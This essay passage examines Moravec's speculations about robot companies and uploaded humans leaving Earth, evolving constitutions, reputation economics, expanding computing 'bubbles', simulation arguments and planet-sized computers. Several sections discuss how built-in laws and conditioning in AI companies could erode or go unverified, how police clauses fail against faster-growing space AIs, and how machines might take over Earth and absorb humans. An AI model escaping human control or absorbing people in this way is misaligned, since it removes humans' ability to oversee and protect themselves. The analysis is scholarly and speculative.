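In return, Earth makes a severance payment large enough to set up a comfortable homestead in space, and promises neither to help nor to hinder the emigrant again. Voters might also let people hedge by copying themselves. One copy, psychologically altered to prefer staying, would remain on Earth and help pay for a bolder copy to emigrate.

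The bargain gives people a legal way to convert, so Earth does not have to hunt down those who would otherwise do it in secret. But Earth gives start-up money to the people Moravec thought too dangerous to live nearby and gives up all say in what they become, so the bargain makes Earth safer only if they stay away. If they came back as a threat, Earth would have to rely on its robot companies, which Moravec thought might join in a planetary defence.

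### How companies get loose

Companies leave for commercial reasons. In Moravec's scheme, a robot company has powerful reasoning and simulation modules that work out plans, and much simpler conditioning modules that mark the likely results as good or bad. Human voters would have the law written into the conditioning modules, perhaps the entire body of corporate law, with human rights and antitrust provisions and weights to settle conflicts between them. Such a company would not want to cheat, but it might still interpret its laws creatively, so Moravec expected a period of tuning.

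Peter McCluskey doubted that anyone could install such motives. In the July 1993 Extropians Digest, from the Extropians mailing list, he wrote that Moravec's plan suits machines designed piece by piece, with a separate module for each function. He thought intelligence was more likely to come from connectionism, meaning networks of simple units that learn, or from uploading. He argued that uploaded people would refuse to be slaves. In a learning network, he thought, the training that produces intelligence rewards independent thought throughout, which fits badly with rewarding obedience, and he couldn't think how anyone would check that the conditioning worked. Engineers later built their most capable AI systems as learning networks, so his objection carries more weight now than it did in 1993.

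Companies then leave Earth for two reasons. Voters heavily tax large and dangerous facilities on the planet, and automation makes ordinary goods too cheap to be profitable. A company survives only by inventing new products faster than its rivals, which takes enormous research projects. In space it can build large structures, handle great amounts of energy, compute on a huge scale and keep dangerous organisms in isolation. The company needs to launch only a small "seed" to an asteroid, where robots use local material and sunlight to build the rest. The finished research division sends product designs home and receives market news.

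Sunlight in space provides less energy farther from the Sun. A square metre receives about 1,360 watts at Earth's distance but only about 190 in the asteroid belt, 2.7 times as far out. That is roughly what the ground on Earth receives on average over day and night. However, companies in the belt would have room for vast, lightweight mirrors and would pay no tax on them. A company that mainly wanted power would move towards the Sun, since a square metre at Mercury's distance receives about 9,000 watts.

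A division in space stays under control as long as its parent company needs human customers. If the parent goes out of business, nobody supervises the division any more. "The result," Moravec says in *Superhumanism*, Platt's 1995 profile for Wired, "is self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife." Such failures would be common, because Moravec's companies compete fiercely and his antitrust rules break up any that grow too large, which creates more companies that can fail.

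Moravec gives two reasons why the built-in laws of an orphaned division lose their force. The division is far from people and taxes, so it rarely meets a situation to which the laws apply. It also keeps redesigning itself, with no voters to correct the result. If, for illustration, each redesign had a 1 per cent chance of dropping an unused clause, about 37 divisions in 100 would still have the clause after 100 redesigns, and fewer than one in 100 after 500. Self-copying probes face the same problem with a built-in rule to stop copying.

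An obvious safeguard would be a clause that shuts down a division when its parent company fails. Moravec thought well-built companies would be "happy to die to ensure their legality", so they should accept such a clause. But it would have to work in every bankruptcy, because even one surviving division could grow and start others.

### Life among the Exes

Moravec called both ex-humans and ex-companies in exile Exes. They trade design tips and rebuild themselves until nobody can tell from an Ex's form whether it began as a person or a firm. He compared their world to a drop of pond water under a microscope, except that the creatures could be as large as planets, think far better than people and often change shape by design.

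The Exes specialise, with some defending territory near planets, close to the Sun or out among the comets, and others leaving for the stars. Moravec didn't explain why different Exes would prefer different places, but the Landauer limit suggests a reason. An object a hundred times as far from the Sun as Earth gets a ten-thousandth of the sunlight and settles at about a tenth of the temperature, so it can erase ten times as many bits with each joule. An Ex with little stored energy and plenty of time might do well there, while one that needs to think fast would stay near the Sun.

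The Exes barter inventions, skills and even whole personalities. Large ones absorb small ones, and sometimes divide or plant colonies. Parasites, both hardware and software, live off the rest, and many start as parts of a larger being. An Ex that can't keep up with its neighbours is "likely to be eaten", and the eater reorganises the victim's matter, energy and useful thoughts for its own purposes.

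The same may happen to people who wait too long to leave Earth. Moravec compares them to newly hatched turtles crossing a beach under hungry birds. Some might agree on the terms of their absorption in advance, which he likens to graduates meeting recruiters or Faust taking bids for his soul. The severance payment buys a comfortable homestead, but the neighbours may already be as large as planets. Exile therefore becomes a worse bargain every year, and anyone who means to leave has good reason to go early.

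Moravec nevertheless expected little war. He thought superintelligences should have the foresight to end most conflicts in surrenders, compromises, joint ventures or mergers. He told Platt that "fighting wastes energy, and a third entity can eat the pieces." In reply to Moravec's chapter in the Extropians Digest (1993), Robin Hanson asked whether stupidity is really what causes war. Moravec answered that he had meant that it only sometimes does, and cited the nuclear standoff, in which both sides held back because they understood the consequences.

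Two Exes could both do better by bargaining than by fighting, though the weaker one would still lose resources. Suppose each holds 100 units. A fight would destroy a fifth of the total and leave the rest to the winner, and the stronger Ex would win seven times in ten. On average, fighting leaves the stronger with 0.7 × 160 = 112 units and the weaker with 48. Both do better if they divide the 200 units peacefully and the stronger gets between 112 and 152. The weaker therefore gives up at least 12 units without a fight. If the stronger would win 95 times in 100, it would accept no less than 152 units, so the weaker would have to give up at least 52.

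Scavengers can change this by taking enough of the wreckage to raise the loss from a fifth to three fifths. The stronger Ex can then expect at most 0.95 × 80 = 76 units from a fight, less than the 100 it already has, so its threat to fight is not credible. Moravec's remark about the third entity is therefore an argument for peace between equals. The argument is much weaker for a small Ex beside a huge one, because their fight would be short and leave little wreckage. The strong can still absorb the weak under this kind of peace, but they do it by negotiation.

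### Constitutions under selection

Exes would grow "less by reproduction than reconstruction". Ordinary evolution works in small blind steps, so no animal could suddenly switch to an iron skeleton. An Ex could rebuild its own body and mind the way engineers rework a design, changing the material but keeping the form. Radios kept ingenious circuit designs when they went from vacuum tubes to transistors, and bridges kept the arch when they went from stone to iron.

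Moravec thought that Darwinian selection would still ultimately determine which Exes survive, because foresight is poor, especially about beings more complex than the forecaster, and a prototype reveals only problems that appear quickly. An Ex that made one big mistake, or too many small ones, would die. The few that happened to choose well would produce the next generations.

An Ex can't predict the results of changing its deepest habits, so Moravec expected it to divide its mind into a detailed design, which it would change often, and a constitution of general principles, which it would hardly ever change and would deliberately not question. He compared the two to a country's laws and constitution, or to a person's general knowledge and fundamental beliefs. He called the constitutions "both the DNA and the moral code of the postbiological world". An Ex would occasionally amend its constitution,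 by accident or after long study, or adopt part of another's. Exes with better constitutions would slowly become more numerous and those with very bad ones would die out, so the constitutions would evolve.

Selection can work in this way even if Exes rarely have offspring, provided that they differ in how fast they grow and that their constitutions last. Let x be the share of all resources that belongs to Exes with constitution A. Suppose their holdings grow faster than everyone else's by a rate s, and that they abandon A at a rate μ. Then

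dx/dt = s x(1 − x) − μx.

If s is 1 per cent a year and no Ex amends its constitution, A grows from a millionth of all resources to half in about 1,400 years, a short time for beings that hope to live for ever. If 0.1 per cent of the Exes that have A abandon it each year, A settles at a share of 1 − μ/s, or 90 per cent. If 2 per cent abandon it, A disappears even though it is the better constitution. Selection can therefore act on constitutions only if Exes amend them more slowly than the good ones spread, so it matters a great deal that they rarely amend them. Selection also needs many independent Exes, because if mergers left only one, its constitution would have no rivals.

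Moravec hoped that ex-humans would stay decent, asking why anyone would choose to become a psychopath, and he expected ex-companies to keep much of corporate law. This seems to conflict with his earlier claim that the built-in laws of ex-companies will lose their significance. Both can be true if an ex-company moves the old laws into its constitution before they lose their force, but he didn't say why it would. Even a carefully kept constitution survives only while it helps its owner compete. *Moravec article available* (Hanson, 2000) quotes another essay in which Moravec makes this point himself: "in the long run, survival requires change in directions not of your own choosing."

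### Reputation and the danger of being eaten

Moravec expects decency to last mainly because of reputation. A person can keep up relationships with about two hundred others, but an Ex could remember the conduct of billions, much as a credit bureau does. Trustworthy Exes would find partners more easily than cheats would, and because Exes are immortal, a bad reputation would last a very long time.

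The standard theory of repeated dealings supports him up to a point. Suppose an Ex can gain G by cheating a partner once, but then loses trade worth V every year for ever. If it discounts future gains at a rate r per year, honesty pays as long as

V/r > G.

A patient immortal might have an r of 0.1 per cent. Its reputation would then be worth 1,000 years of trade, more than it could gain from almost any single fraud.

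But an Ex that may be eaten isn't immortal. If its chance of being eaten is h per year, the value of its reputation falls to V/(r + h). With h at 5 per cent, it is worth only about 20 years of trade. This danger shortens the Ex's horizon and makes worthwhile the frauds that reputation was supposed to prevent. An Ex close to falling behind has the strongest reason to cheat, because a theft might save it and it may not live to suffer the consequences.

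Reputation also gives little protection to slow Exes. An Ex that has fallen far behind has almost nothing left to trade, so a neighbour that eats it gains all its matter and loses very little business. The neighbour's reputation suffers only if other Exes disapprove, which they are unlikely to do if people who leave Earth late are routinely eaten, as Moravec expected they might be. Reputation does give some protection to people who negotiate their absorption beforehand, since an Ex known to keep its promises will attract more of them. The incentive to keep those promises weakens as newcomers run out, and by then those already absorbed cannot enforce the terms.

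Constant redesign also makes reputation harder to track. Exes merge, divide and exchange parts of their personalities, so it may be unclear who should answer for an old fraud. A lasting constitution would help, because partners could rely on it while everything else about an Ex changed. But they would need to be able to inspect it and confirm that it governs what the Ex does. McCluskey raised the same difficulty about conditioning.

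### What protects Earth

If falling behind in space means being eaten, Earth is an obvious target. It is large, its people live on pensions, and Moravec says the freer, more competitive frontier will develop faster than Earth's tame economy. To protect Earth, he relies on "police" clauses in the built-in laws of its companies. These clauses make law-abiding companies act together against any that turn outlaw, by refusing to deal with them or, if necessary, by force. Voters could extend the clauses to cover threats from the solar system, and the companies would then form a planetary defence.

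This might stop a single rogue company or an early attack, but it can't hold if the frontier keeps growing faster than the defenders. If the defenders start out ten times as strong as the Exes but double their strength every ten years while the Exes double theirs every five, they lose their lead after 33 years. After a century, the Exes are about a hundred times as strong. Moravec's own safeguards slow the defenders further, because high taxes drive the largest projects off the planet and the antitrust clauses split up any company that grows big enough to match a large Ex.

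Hanson attacked Moravec's division between Earth and space in the Extropians Digest. He was not yet an economist, and said that futurists' sloppiness about economics was one reason he wanted to study it. He thought Moravec had put "a peaceful socialist Earth" beside "a dog-eat-dog scramble in space", and that the two places hardly differ enough to need such different politics. He argued that if people can impose strict laws on robot companies on Earth, they should be able to do so in the rest of the solar system, and that if competition dooms slow, regulated economies in space, it should doom them on Earth too. Hanson suspected that Moravec was torn between two visions of the future and had assigned each its own place.

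A partial answer to Hanson is that Earth starts with all the companies, customers and voters while the frontier starts empty, so a government might control Earth long after it had lost track of the frontier. That makes the division plausible as a stage but not necessarily permanent, and Moravec didn't claim that it would last. In the next issue of the Extropians Digest, he replied that in the easiest future the robots "simply take over as soon as they can". His own version "holds the fort a little longer", in one unusual place and thanks to clever engineering. Earth's welfare system could do little against the wildlife outside, but the planet would be equipped to defend itself "temporarily".

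He conceded more to Platt, who pointed out that the police clauses are a second set of rules for dealing with robots that have broken the first, and that the system looked unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed. Everything would depend on how people designed the machines and their laws, which he thought would be the most important thing humanity ever did. Once the minds in space had outgrown the machines on Earth and wanted the planet for themselves, he didn't expect humanity to last long, though he thought the takeover would be "swift and painless". The synopsis of *Robot* says that tame machines will protect people "for a while", but that the future belongs to the wild ones.

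## Moravec's expanding cyberspace

Moravec's Exes, the companies and former humans that have left Earth, start out with bodies, territory and neighbours, but he didn't expect them to keep the bodies. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec (1992) predicted that competition would turn every settled part of the universe into a "cyberspace", a region of physical space in which all the matter computes. He wrote the text in May 1992 for a talk to the American Library Association, and Asbahr (1992) posted it to Usenet discussion groups that October as *Hans Moravec's Speech*. In *The Senses Have no Future*, a paper for a congress in Bonn, Moravec (1997) explained more fully how the change would happen. He reused some of the paper's wording in *Robot*.

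### From robots to a bubble of thought

The process begins with robots spreading outwards and turning raw matter into machines for further expansion. Those at the edge always have empty territory in front of them. Those behind it are surrounded by established neighbours and can expand only at their expense, so Moravec expected a "battle of wits" there. A robot that understands matter better than its neighbour may push into the neighbour's space by force, by threats or by promising a profitable merger, while one that understands minds better may send gifts of useful information that slowly make the receiver serve the sender's purposes.

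Nearly every robot is soon in this position because of the geometry of expansion. If the frontier moves outwards at a steady speed, the settled volume grows as the cube of the time t in years, so the fraction added each year is about 3/t. That is 0.3 per cent a year after 1,000 years and 0.0003 per cent after a million. If the robots also double the computing they get from the same matter every century, a gain of 0.7 per cent a year, this improvement adds more computing than the new territory does from about year 430 onwards.

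To keep up, a robot must therefore rebuild what it already has. It turns idle matter into computing elements, then does the same with its limbs and sense organs, which are of little use when it has no room to move. It then shrinks the elements so that they run faster and more of them fit. Eventually the old bodies join into a single fabric, and the minds move through it as software. A being then has no physical boundary, and its identity consists of the exchanges of information it can establish and defend.

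Moravec expected this conversion to spread faster than the robots had, overtake them, and become "a bubble of Mind expanding at near lightspeed". This is plausible in territory the robots have already reached, because a design for better computers can travel there as a signal, while robots have to move their own mass. If robots advance at 10% of the speed of light for 10,000 years and a conversion wave then follows at 90%, it catches them 1,250 years later, 1,125 light-years from the starting point.

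At the frontier, this advantage disappears because nothing there can receive a signal. A physical carrier still has to go first, and the bubble can't expand faster than the carrier travels. Moravec didn't say what the carrier would be. If it flies at 99 per cent of light speed in hops of 10 light-years, the front averages 95 per cent only if each stop lasts no more than five months. Hops of 1,000 light-years would allow stops of 42 years. As in Hanson's race, time spent refining a site is worthwhile only if it improves launches enough to make up for the delay. The front seems more likely to be a thin layer of fast, simple probes, with the conversion following some way behind. Moravec had described something close to this to Platt in 1995, when he spoke of a "sphere of cyberspace with a robot shell".

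### How many minds would fit

In his 1992 estimate, Moravec assumed only conventional physics, with 100 atoms to store each bit. He thought a human brain would take less than 10¹⁵ bits, and allowed a thousand times as much for a person with a body and surroundings. A city of a million people would therefore take 10²⁴ bits. The right-hand column repeats his calculation with a better figure for the number of atoms.

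| | Moravec, 1992 | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms in the solar system | 10⁵⁶ | 10⁵⁷ |
| Cities per solar system | 10³⁰ | 10³¹ |
| Cities per galaxy of 10¹¹ stars | 10⁴¹ | 10⁴² |
| Cities in a visible universe of 10¹¹ galaxies | 10⁵¹ | 10⁵³ |

His last step is off by a factor of ten, since 10⁴¹ cities in each of 10¹¹ galaxies make 10⁵², not 10⁵¹. The other factor of ten comes from the Sun, which alone has about 10⁵⁷ atoms. Neither error matters to his argument, which would hold even with much larger ones. If the Sun is off limits, the planets, chiefly Jupiter, still have some 10⁵⁴ atoms and room for 10²⁸ cities, a million times his count of the stars in the visible universe. If Armstrong and Sandberg's figure of 4.1 billion reachable galaxies is right, the accelerating expansion of space puts about 96 per cent of his 10¹¹ galaxies out of reach, but this lowers the exponent by little more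 than one.

Power is a more serious constraint, because a stored mind does nothing until something runs it. In 1997 Moravec put the brain's computing power at 10¹³ instructions per second. If each instruction erases one bit at 300 kelvin, the Landauer limit implies that a mind needs at least about 3 × 10⁻⁸ watts, so the Sun's whole output could run at most some 10³⁴ minds at human speed. In his scheme the solar system could store 10³⁶ minds, so at any moment about 99 in every 100 would be waiting to run. His calculation also uses the Sun's atoms as memory, and a Sun converted to memory would no longer shine.

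The 1997 paper drops the caution about physics and uses the Bekenstein bound, the limit on how much information a region of given size and energy can hold. Moravec's figures agree with the formula:

| Object | Mass (kg) | Radius (m) | Bound from the formula (bits) | Moravec's figure (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen atom | 1.7 × 10⁻²⁷ | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2 × 10⁶ | 10⁶ |
| Human body | 70 | 1 | 2 × 10⁴⁵ | 10⁴⁵ |
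| Earth | 6 × 10²⁴ | 6.4 × 10⁶ | 10⁷⁵ | 10⁷⁵ |
| Solar system, out to Neptune | 2 × 10³⁰ | 4.5 × 10¹² | 2 × 10⁸⁶ | 10⁸⁶ |
| Galaxy | 2 × 10⁴² | 5 × 10²⁰ | 3 × 10¹⁰⁶ | 10¹⁰⁶ |

On these figures, the matter of one human body could hold a quadrillion minds, each with a quadrillion times the capacity of a human mind. But they come from an upper bound, which doesn't show that anybody could build something close to it.

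Moravec sketched a way to store more than one bit per atom by turning an atom's mass into many low-energy photons, each of which would store a bit. He noted that photons of lower energy take up more space and take longer to read. The mass of a 70-kilogram body would make about 6 × 10⁴³ photons with a wavelength of two metres, which is within a factor of 30 of the bound. A further difficulty is that identical photons in the same state cannot be told apart, so they can record only their total number, which takes about 145 bits to write down.

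Photons of many different wavelengths store far more, and heat radiation is the best mixture. Heat radiation with the same energy in a ball of one metre's radius would have a temperature of about 200 million kelvin and hold some 4 × 10³³ bits. This is still about 400 billion times less than the bound allows, but on Moravec's figures it would be enough to store the world's population 400,000 times over. If released, the radiation would explode with the force of 1,500 megatonnes of TNT.

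The bound also limits how long robots can keep growing in place. Moravec's 1992 estimate for the solar system, which assumed one bit per 100 atoms, is about 106 doublings below his 1997 figure of 10⁸⁶ bits. At one doubling per century, robots would reach that figure in less than 11,000 years, and after that they could grow only by expanding into new territory.

In *Robot*, Moravec looked for better materials than atoms. Case (2000), in *Progress in Robotics*, describes one of them, "Higgsinium", in which hypothetical heavy particles called higgsinos replace electrons. It would be a trillion times as dense as normal matter and support circuits a million times as fast, but no experiment has found a higgsino. The book also has diagrams, listed in Moravec's *Image supplement for ROBOT*, of computers that use loops in time to solve hard problems and play chess. Case observed that long-range technical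 forecasts have usually been too conservative, and suspected that Moravec had avoided this mistake "with room to spare".

### Why faster thought makes space seem larger

If everything in a cyberspace speeds up together, its inhabitants notice no change in their immediate surroundings. Light, however, does not speed up. A mind that thinks S times as fast as before experiences a message over a distance d as taking

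S × d / c.

Moravec imagined hardware fast enough to give a mind a subjective year in every second, which makes S about 3 × 10⁷. To such a mind, a signal crossing the Earth's diameter would seem to take 15 days. A signal to the Moon would seem to take 15 months, one to the Sun 500 years, and one to the nearest star more than 130 million years. Each increase in speed therefore makes all places seem further apart.

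Moravec argued that better computing in effect enlarges the universe. If thought becomes twice as fast, subjective distances double and space seems eight times as large. Denser storage fills the extra room by putting more data and minds between any two points. Moravec compared this to the steady-state theory of Fred Hoyle, Hermann Bondi and Thomas Gold, in which new hydrogen atoms appear just fast enough to keep the density of an expanding universe constant.

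It also breaks the universe up, which fits badly with a single "bubble of Mind". If the parts of a mind must exchange signals within a tenth of a subjective second, a mind that experiences a year every second has to fit into about a metre. A mind as wide as Neptune's orbit would have to think 300,000 times more slowly than a person. Moravec acknowledged part of this. He thought that ideas and entire personalities would spread at the speed of light and that the boundaries between minds would be fluid, but that distance, incompatible ways of thinking and deliberate choice would keep some minds apart, so selection among rivals would continue.

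### Human minds in a market for memory

The pigs of Moravec's title are human minds trying to make a living in cyberspace. In his scenario, people enter it gradually, first by wearing a harness that feeds their senses from a distant robot or a simulated world. As their bodies age, they connect their nerves directly to the electronics and discard the harness, the sense organs and most of the body. When the brain begins to fail, they replace it bit by bit with artificial parts. This form of uploading leaves the person as a pattern that can move from one computer to another.

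Moravec argued that an uploaded mind would need a simulated body to stay sane, since people start to hallucinate after about twelve hours in a sensory-deprivation tank. A chess program, by contrast, works directly on a compact mathematical description of the game, without representing wooden pieces or an opponent's stare. Moravec regarded it as more truly bodiless than any uploaded person could be.

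The inhabitants of Moravec's cyberspace pay for memory and computing time with what they earn as builders, designers, agents, bankers or artists, and those who can't cover their costs shrink, disappear or merge with others. A human there needs a simulated body and surroundings, which Moravec estimated take a thousand times as much memory as the mind itself, so a human could pay up to a thousand times as much rent as an equally intelligent AI. The human is also slower, because every exchange has to be translated into familiar images, with other programs shown as animals or demons and accounts as gold coins, and the mind then has to turn the images back into abstractions. Moravec compared such a person to a diver in a heavy suit among acrobatic dolphins.

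The obvious remedy is for the human to cut costs, first by dropping every simulated detail that nobody notices, then by replacing some inner mental processes with better programs bought from the AIs. After enough of these purchases, the result "could in no sense be considered any longer human". In 1992 Moravec thought that a few people might support themselves with human-flavoured art while others felt a strong incentive to change. By 1997 he thought that most would have no choice, and *The Senses Have No Future* ends with the conclusion that such a mind "will have become an AI".

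This conclusion assumes that everyone must earn a living. A person who owned enough memory outright could stay human for as long as the power lasted, however high rents rose, much as a pensioner can live in a paid-off house in an expensive city. In Moravec's battle of wits, however, stronger neighbours may seize the memory or persuade its owner to give it up. The survival of human minds in a cyberspace therefore depends more on whether their property is secure than on how efficient the minds are.

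### What happens to Earth

In 1997 Moravec wrote that Earth's robot defenders would be helpless against the conversion, because it would take over the matter they are made of. There would also be little warning. A front that starts ten light-years away and travels at 99 per cent of light speed arrives 37 days after the first light from it. Earth has even less time, since it lies at the centre of the expansion.

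Moravec told Platt that the converted region would glow warmly when seen from outside, with hardly anything visible on a human scale because the activity would be subatomic. The Landauer limit would lead one to expect such a glow.

The bubble would memorise whatever it consumed. Moravec's examples include geological wonders, the Voyager spacecraft, early robots on their way to other stars, and entire alien biospheres. The inhabitants of those biospheres might live on as simulations without noticing any change, and so might the people of Earth, with simulated robots still on guard. The absorbed beings become "valued parts" of their powerful patrons in the 1997 paper and "valued houseguests" in *Robot*, as quoted in Walker's *Download Robot* (1999). The second phrase is friendlier, but these guests would exist only in their host's memory and depend entirely on its continued interest.

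Moravec told Platt that preserving humanity would take very little of the machines' resources, even with a model accurate down to the atom. Whether that is true depends on which of his capacity figures one uses. Earth has about 10⁵⁰ atoms. At 100 bits per atom, a complete model takes 10⁵² bits, which is all the memory that the planets of the solar system can supply at one bit per 100 atoms. The model would use a small share of the machines' memory only if they stored information at a density much closer to the Bekenstein bound, or if they left out most of the atoms. His compressed version of the world's population takes just 10²⁸ bits.

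Whether anyone would survive this depends, as with Tipler's resurrection, on whether a mind is a pattern.

### The claim that we are living in a replay

If future minds can simulate the people they absorb, they can also simulate people who died long before. Moravec argued in 1992 that a powerful enough mind could recall a past event in such detail that the people in it would be alive again. Minds so vast and long-lived would need to spend only a minute part of their effort on human history to replay all of it many times, sometimes faithfully and sometimes with changes. The original happened at most once. With N replays of equal size, and no way to tell from inside which version one is in, the chance of being in the original is

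1 / (N + 1).

Moravec concluded that the present moment "almost certainly is" part of a replay, most likely of events that never took place. He told Platt that the chance that things are as they seem was essentially negligible, but that one might as well pretend they are real.

An estimate of the energy needed supports his argument. Suppose 100 billion people have lived for 50 years each. At 10¹³ instructions per second for each brain, and a thousand times that for bodies and surroundings, one replay of all their lives takes about 1.6 × 10³⁶ instructions. If each instruction erases one bit at 300 kelvin, a billionth of the Sun's output would power about 80 complete replays every second.

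The other premises are much less secure, and Moravec mostly left them unstated:

- Minds of this kind will actually come to exist.
- They will want to replay human history, and in enough detail for the people in it to be conscious.
- They will know enough about the past, or will be content to make it up.
- Someone who can't tell which version they are in should treat every version as equally likely.

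Moravec was not certain of the first. He told Platt that his projection of the future was at least 50 per cent probable. If half of the possible futures contain no replays, the chance that we are in a replay should be closer to a half than to certainty. Getting closer to certainty requires the disputed principle that a world is more likely to be ours because it has more observers.

Walker disputed the premise that superior machines would want to replay human minds. She wrote that she had consulted neither amoeba nor chimpanzee for her review and had no urge to replay the contents of their minds, and she expected such machines to delete human data as casually as people empty the trash on a computer. Moravec would reply that a passing interest is enough. That is true if interest is merely rare, but if there is none, more computing power won't help. A machine historian would also have little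 need for conscious subjects, since an efficient mind would use a coarser model if it answered the question equally well.

Moravec imagined minds "somewhere intermediate between Sherlock Holmes and God" that would reconstruct the past from clues in solar-system quantities. Some clues can never be recovered, because light that left Earth in 1800 is still travelling and a bubble that expands more slowly than light will never catch it. Moravec allowed that invention could fill the gaps, but a largely invented history would undermine his argument. Everything we know about computers and the size of the universe would then describe a made-up world and tell us little about what anyone outside it could build.

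Unlike Tipler's theory of resurrection, Moravec's claim doesn't require infinite computing power, so the discovery that the universe's expansion is accelerating doesn't undermine it. Moravec nevertheless called Tipler's cosmology consistent with his own, and Dewdney (1999) reports in *We, robots?* that the last chapter of *Robot* presents the Omega Point as the logical end of evolution.

### How Bostrom's argument differs

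The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the same thought into a much more careful argument in *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* (2003). Let p be the fraction of civilisations at our stage that go on to simulate their ancestors, and N the average number of such simulations that each of these civilisations runs. If every history contains about the same number of people, the fraction of people like us who live in simulations is

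f = pN / (pN + 1).

With N at a million and p at one in a thousand, f is 99.9 per cent. If p is only one in a billion, f falls to 0.1 per cent. Bostrom therefore concluded only that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisations like ours reach the necessary technology, almost none of those that reach it run many such simulations, or we are almost certainly in one. Moravec concluded the third because he assumed that the machines would exist and would be interested in running such simulations.

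Bostrom also stated explicitly that people who can't distinguish their situation from a simulated one should set their credence that they are simulated equal to the fraction f. He used one of Moravec's estimates of the brain's computing power alongside a higher one of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, based on the number of synapses. His simulators need only enough detail to keep the inhabitants from noticing anything odd, rather than a model of every atom, so the argument depends far less on exotic physics.

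### Minds in rocks and waterfalls

Both arguments rely on counting simulations, which Moravec (1998) made nearly impossible in *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence*, a paper that shares its text with the last chapter of *Robot*. A simulated world can run on any kind of computer, at any speed and in any code, and its inhabitants notice no difference. An outside observer needs only a translation from the computer's states into views of the world to read it. In principle the translation can be an enormous table, and for any sequence of states and any history, some table turns one into the other. Moravec accepted that a clock, or the jostling atoms in a rock, can therefore count as a simulation of any possible world, and that each of these worlds is as real to its inhabitants as ours is to us.

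If so, there are infinitely many replays of our history and infinitely many of everything else, so the ratio of replays to originals has no definite value. Moravec instead proposed that we are most likely to find ourselves in the simplest worlds that can contain us, which would explain why physical laws are so stable. By this measure, a replay isn't automatically more likely than the original, because it requires both a physical world and a supermind interested in us. He didn't reconcile this with his earlier claim that replays vastly outnumber the original.

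Holt (1998), in *Dr. Moravec's Cabinet of Wonders*, thought Moravec's conclusion refuted his premise. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had shown that anything whose states never repeat, such as a waterfall, can be interpreted as a computer running any program. Holt argued that anyone unwilling to call waterfalls conscious should therefore give up the idea that computation alone makes a mind. A defender of that idea can reply that a real computer would also have responded correctly to inputs it never received, whereas a waterfall would not. Moravec could not use this defence, because he thought that a script with a reply for every possible input differs from a person only in how it encodes the same relationships.

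Holt then asked why anyone should work to turn the universe into mind if it is mind already. Moravec's essay suggests one answer, that the minds in rocks are lost among countless meaningless interpretations and nobody will ever find them. On that view, converting matter gives minds access to one another but doesn't create them.

Moravec saw that this had "scary moral implications", because a faithful replay of history includes every war and painful death. He argued that whoever runs it is not necessarily more wicked than a novelist with unhappy characters, because the suffering exists in the realm of possible worlds whether or not anyone simulates it. He thought the only real harm was any that reached the simulator's own world. If that argument excuses simulating misery, it also means that simulating happiness deserves no credit, and the 10⁵¹ cities would add no happy lives.

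## Computers the size of planets and stars

Moravec's cyberspace needs matter that computes and energy to run it, but he described the engineering of both only vaguely. In the 1990s some transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, tried to work out what such machines might look like. They did much of this work on the Extropians mailing list, whose members had also criticized Moravec's account of the Exes in detail.

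### Computronium

The word computronium originally had a fairly modest meaning. Two computer scientists at MIT, Tommaso Toffoli and Norman Margolus, introduced it around 1991 while developing CAM-8, a parallel computer that Toffoli (2021) describes as embodying "programmable matter". CAM-8 ran cellular automata, grids of identical cells. Each cell changes its state step by step, following a fixed rule that depends only on its own state and those of nearby cells. Margolus (1993) argued in *CAM-8* that a computer can reach the greatest density physics allows only if its layout is similarly local, because natural forces also act from one place to the next.

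In November 1998 a member of the list asked Eugene Leitl whether he had coined the word. Leitl (1998) replied with a passage from a paper by Margolus, who expected the most powerful general-purpose computers of the distant future to be crystals of identical, reversible elements. All the irregularity would be in the program. If the elements were the size of molecules, a small piece of such a crystal would outperform all the computers then in the world combined. Members of the list used the word more loosely, for matter on any scale that was arranged to compute as well as possible.

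### Jupiter brains

In an August 1999 post, Sandberg named the novelist Olaf Stapledon as probably the first author to suggest a planet-sized mind. He traced the engineering version to Keith Henson, who joked about turning Jupiter into computers that would run enough copies of himself to make up nine-tenths of all people. Perry Metzger probably coined the name "Jupiter brain". List members also competed to propose denser materials. When Billy Brown proposed a shell of crushed stellar matter on the surface of a white dwarf, Yudkowsky (1999) answered in *Jupiter brain substrate* that "Real Powers" use magnetic monopoles, particles that nobody has ever found.

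Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, worked out how large and fast a computer could be. A solid ball of diamond crushes its own centre once its radius exceeds about 9,760 kilometres, one and a half times the Earth's. Halving the density doubles the maximum radius and quadruples the mass, but signals then take longer to cross it.

Heat sets a much tighter limit. A ball produces heat throughout its volume and loses it only through its surface, so if each cubic metre gives off P watts, the largest radius it can have at surface temperature T is

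r = 3σT⁴/P,

where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. Sandberg thought that molecular machinery would fail at around 1,000 kelvin. At that temperature, a ball that produces one watt per cubic metre can be 170 kilometres in radius. A human brain produces about 14,000 watts per cubic metre, and a solid ball of anything that hot would reach the limit at 12 metres.

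A planet-sized computer must therefore erase very little information. Sandberg's example, Zeus, is a diamond sphere with a radius of 9,000 kilometres that runs at 4 kelvin and uses reversible circuits. At that temperature it can shed only 10¹⁰ watts of heat, about the output of ten large power stations, which limits it to 2.6 × 10³² bit erasures a second. Nearly all of its volume is wiring. The processors form an outer layer 1,350 metres thick, much as the cortex covers the connections inside a brain.

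Robert Bradbury, a programmer who also worked on the biology of ageing, called Jupiter brains "an obsolete concept" in *M-Brains trump J-Brains* (1999), because nothing of Jupiter's size could use a star's whole output without melting. To radiate the Sun's power, Jupiter's surface would indeed have to be at 18,000 kelvin, three times as hot as the Sun's. Pumping coolant through a solid computer wouldn't help much. In a post that December, Bradbury estimated that even a nanocomputer of one cubic centimetre would use tens of per cent of its power to circulate coolant, and a planet-sized one more than 99.999 per cent.

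### A shell around the Sun

The alternative is to spread the computer out. Dyson suggested in 1960 that an advanced civilisation would surround its star with collectors to use all of its light. These would be separate objects in orbit, since a rigid shell would not hold together. In a computer built this way, the collectors would also compute, and together they would cover the whole sky as seen from the Sun.

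The Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts (more exactly 3.8). By the Landauer limit, a computer at temperature T that spends all this power P on erasing bits can erase

N = P/(kT ln 2)

of them a second. At 300 kelvin that comes to about 10⁴⁷. All the power ends up as heat, and the outside of the shell must be large enough to radiate it:

r = √(P/4πσT⁴).

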